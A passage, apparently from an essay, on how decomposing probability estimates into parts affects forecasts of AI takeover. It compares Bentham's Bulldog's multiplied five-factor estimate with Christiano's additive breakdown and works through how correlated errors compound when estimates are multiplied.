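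This evidence is encouraging for breakdowns, but indirect. The two forecasting experiments covered events at most a few months away, and nobody in these studies was forecasting anything as remote or unfamiliar as an AI takeover. The experiments' sub-questions were also about things that might cause or signal the event, whereas Christiano divides up the ways the world might end.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* gives a reason to treat multiplied estimates more cautiously than some other breakdowns, since they are especially sensitive to errors that go in the same direction. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities to get 2.6%. If each were 10% too low in relative terms, the answer should be 2.6% × 1.1⁵, or about 4.2%. If each were 10% too high, it should be roughly 1.6%. Christiano adds his parts, so if each were 10% too low, his total would also be only 10%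 too low.
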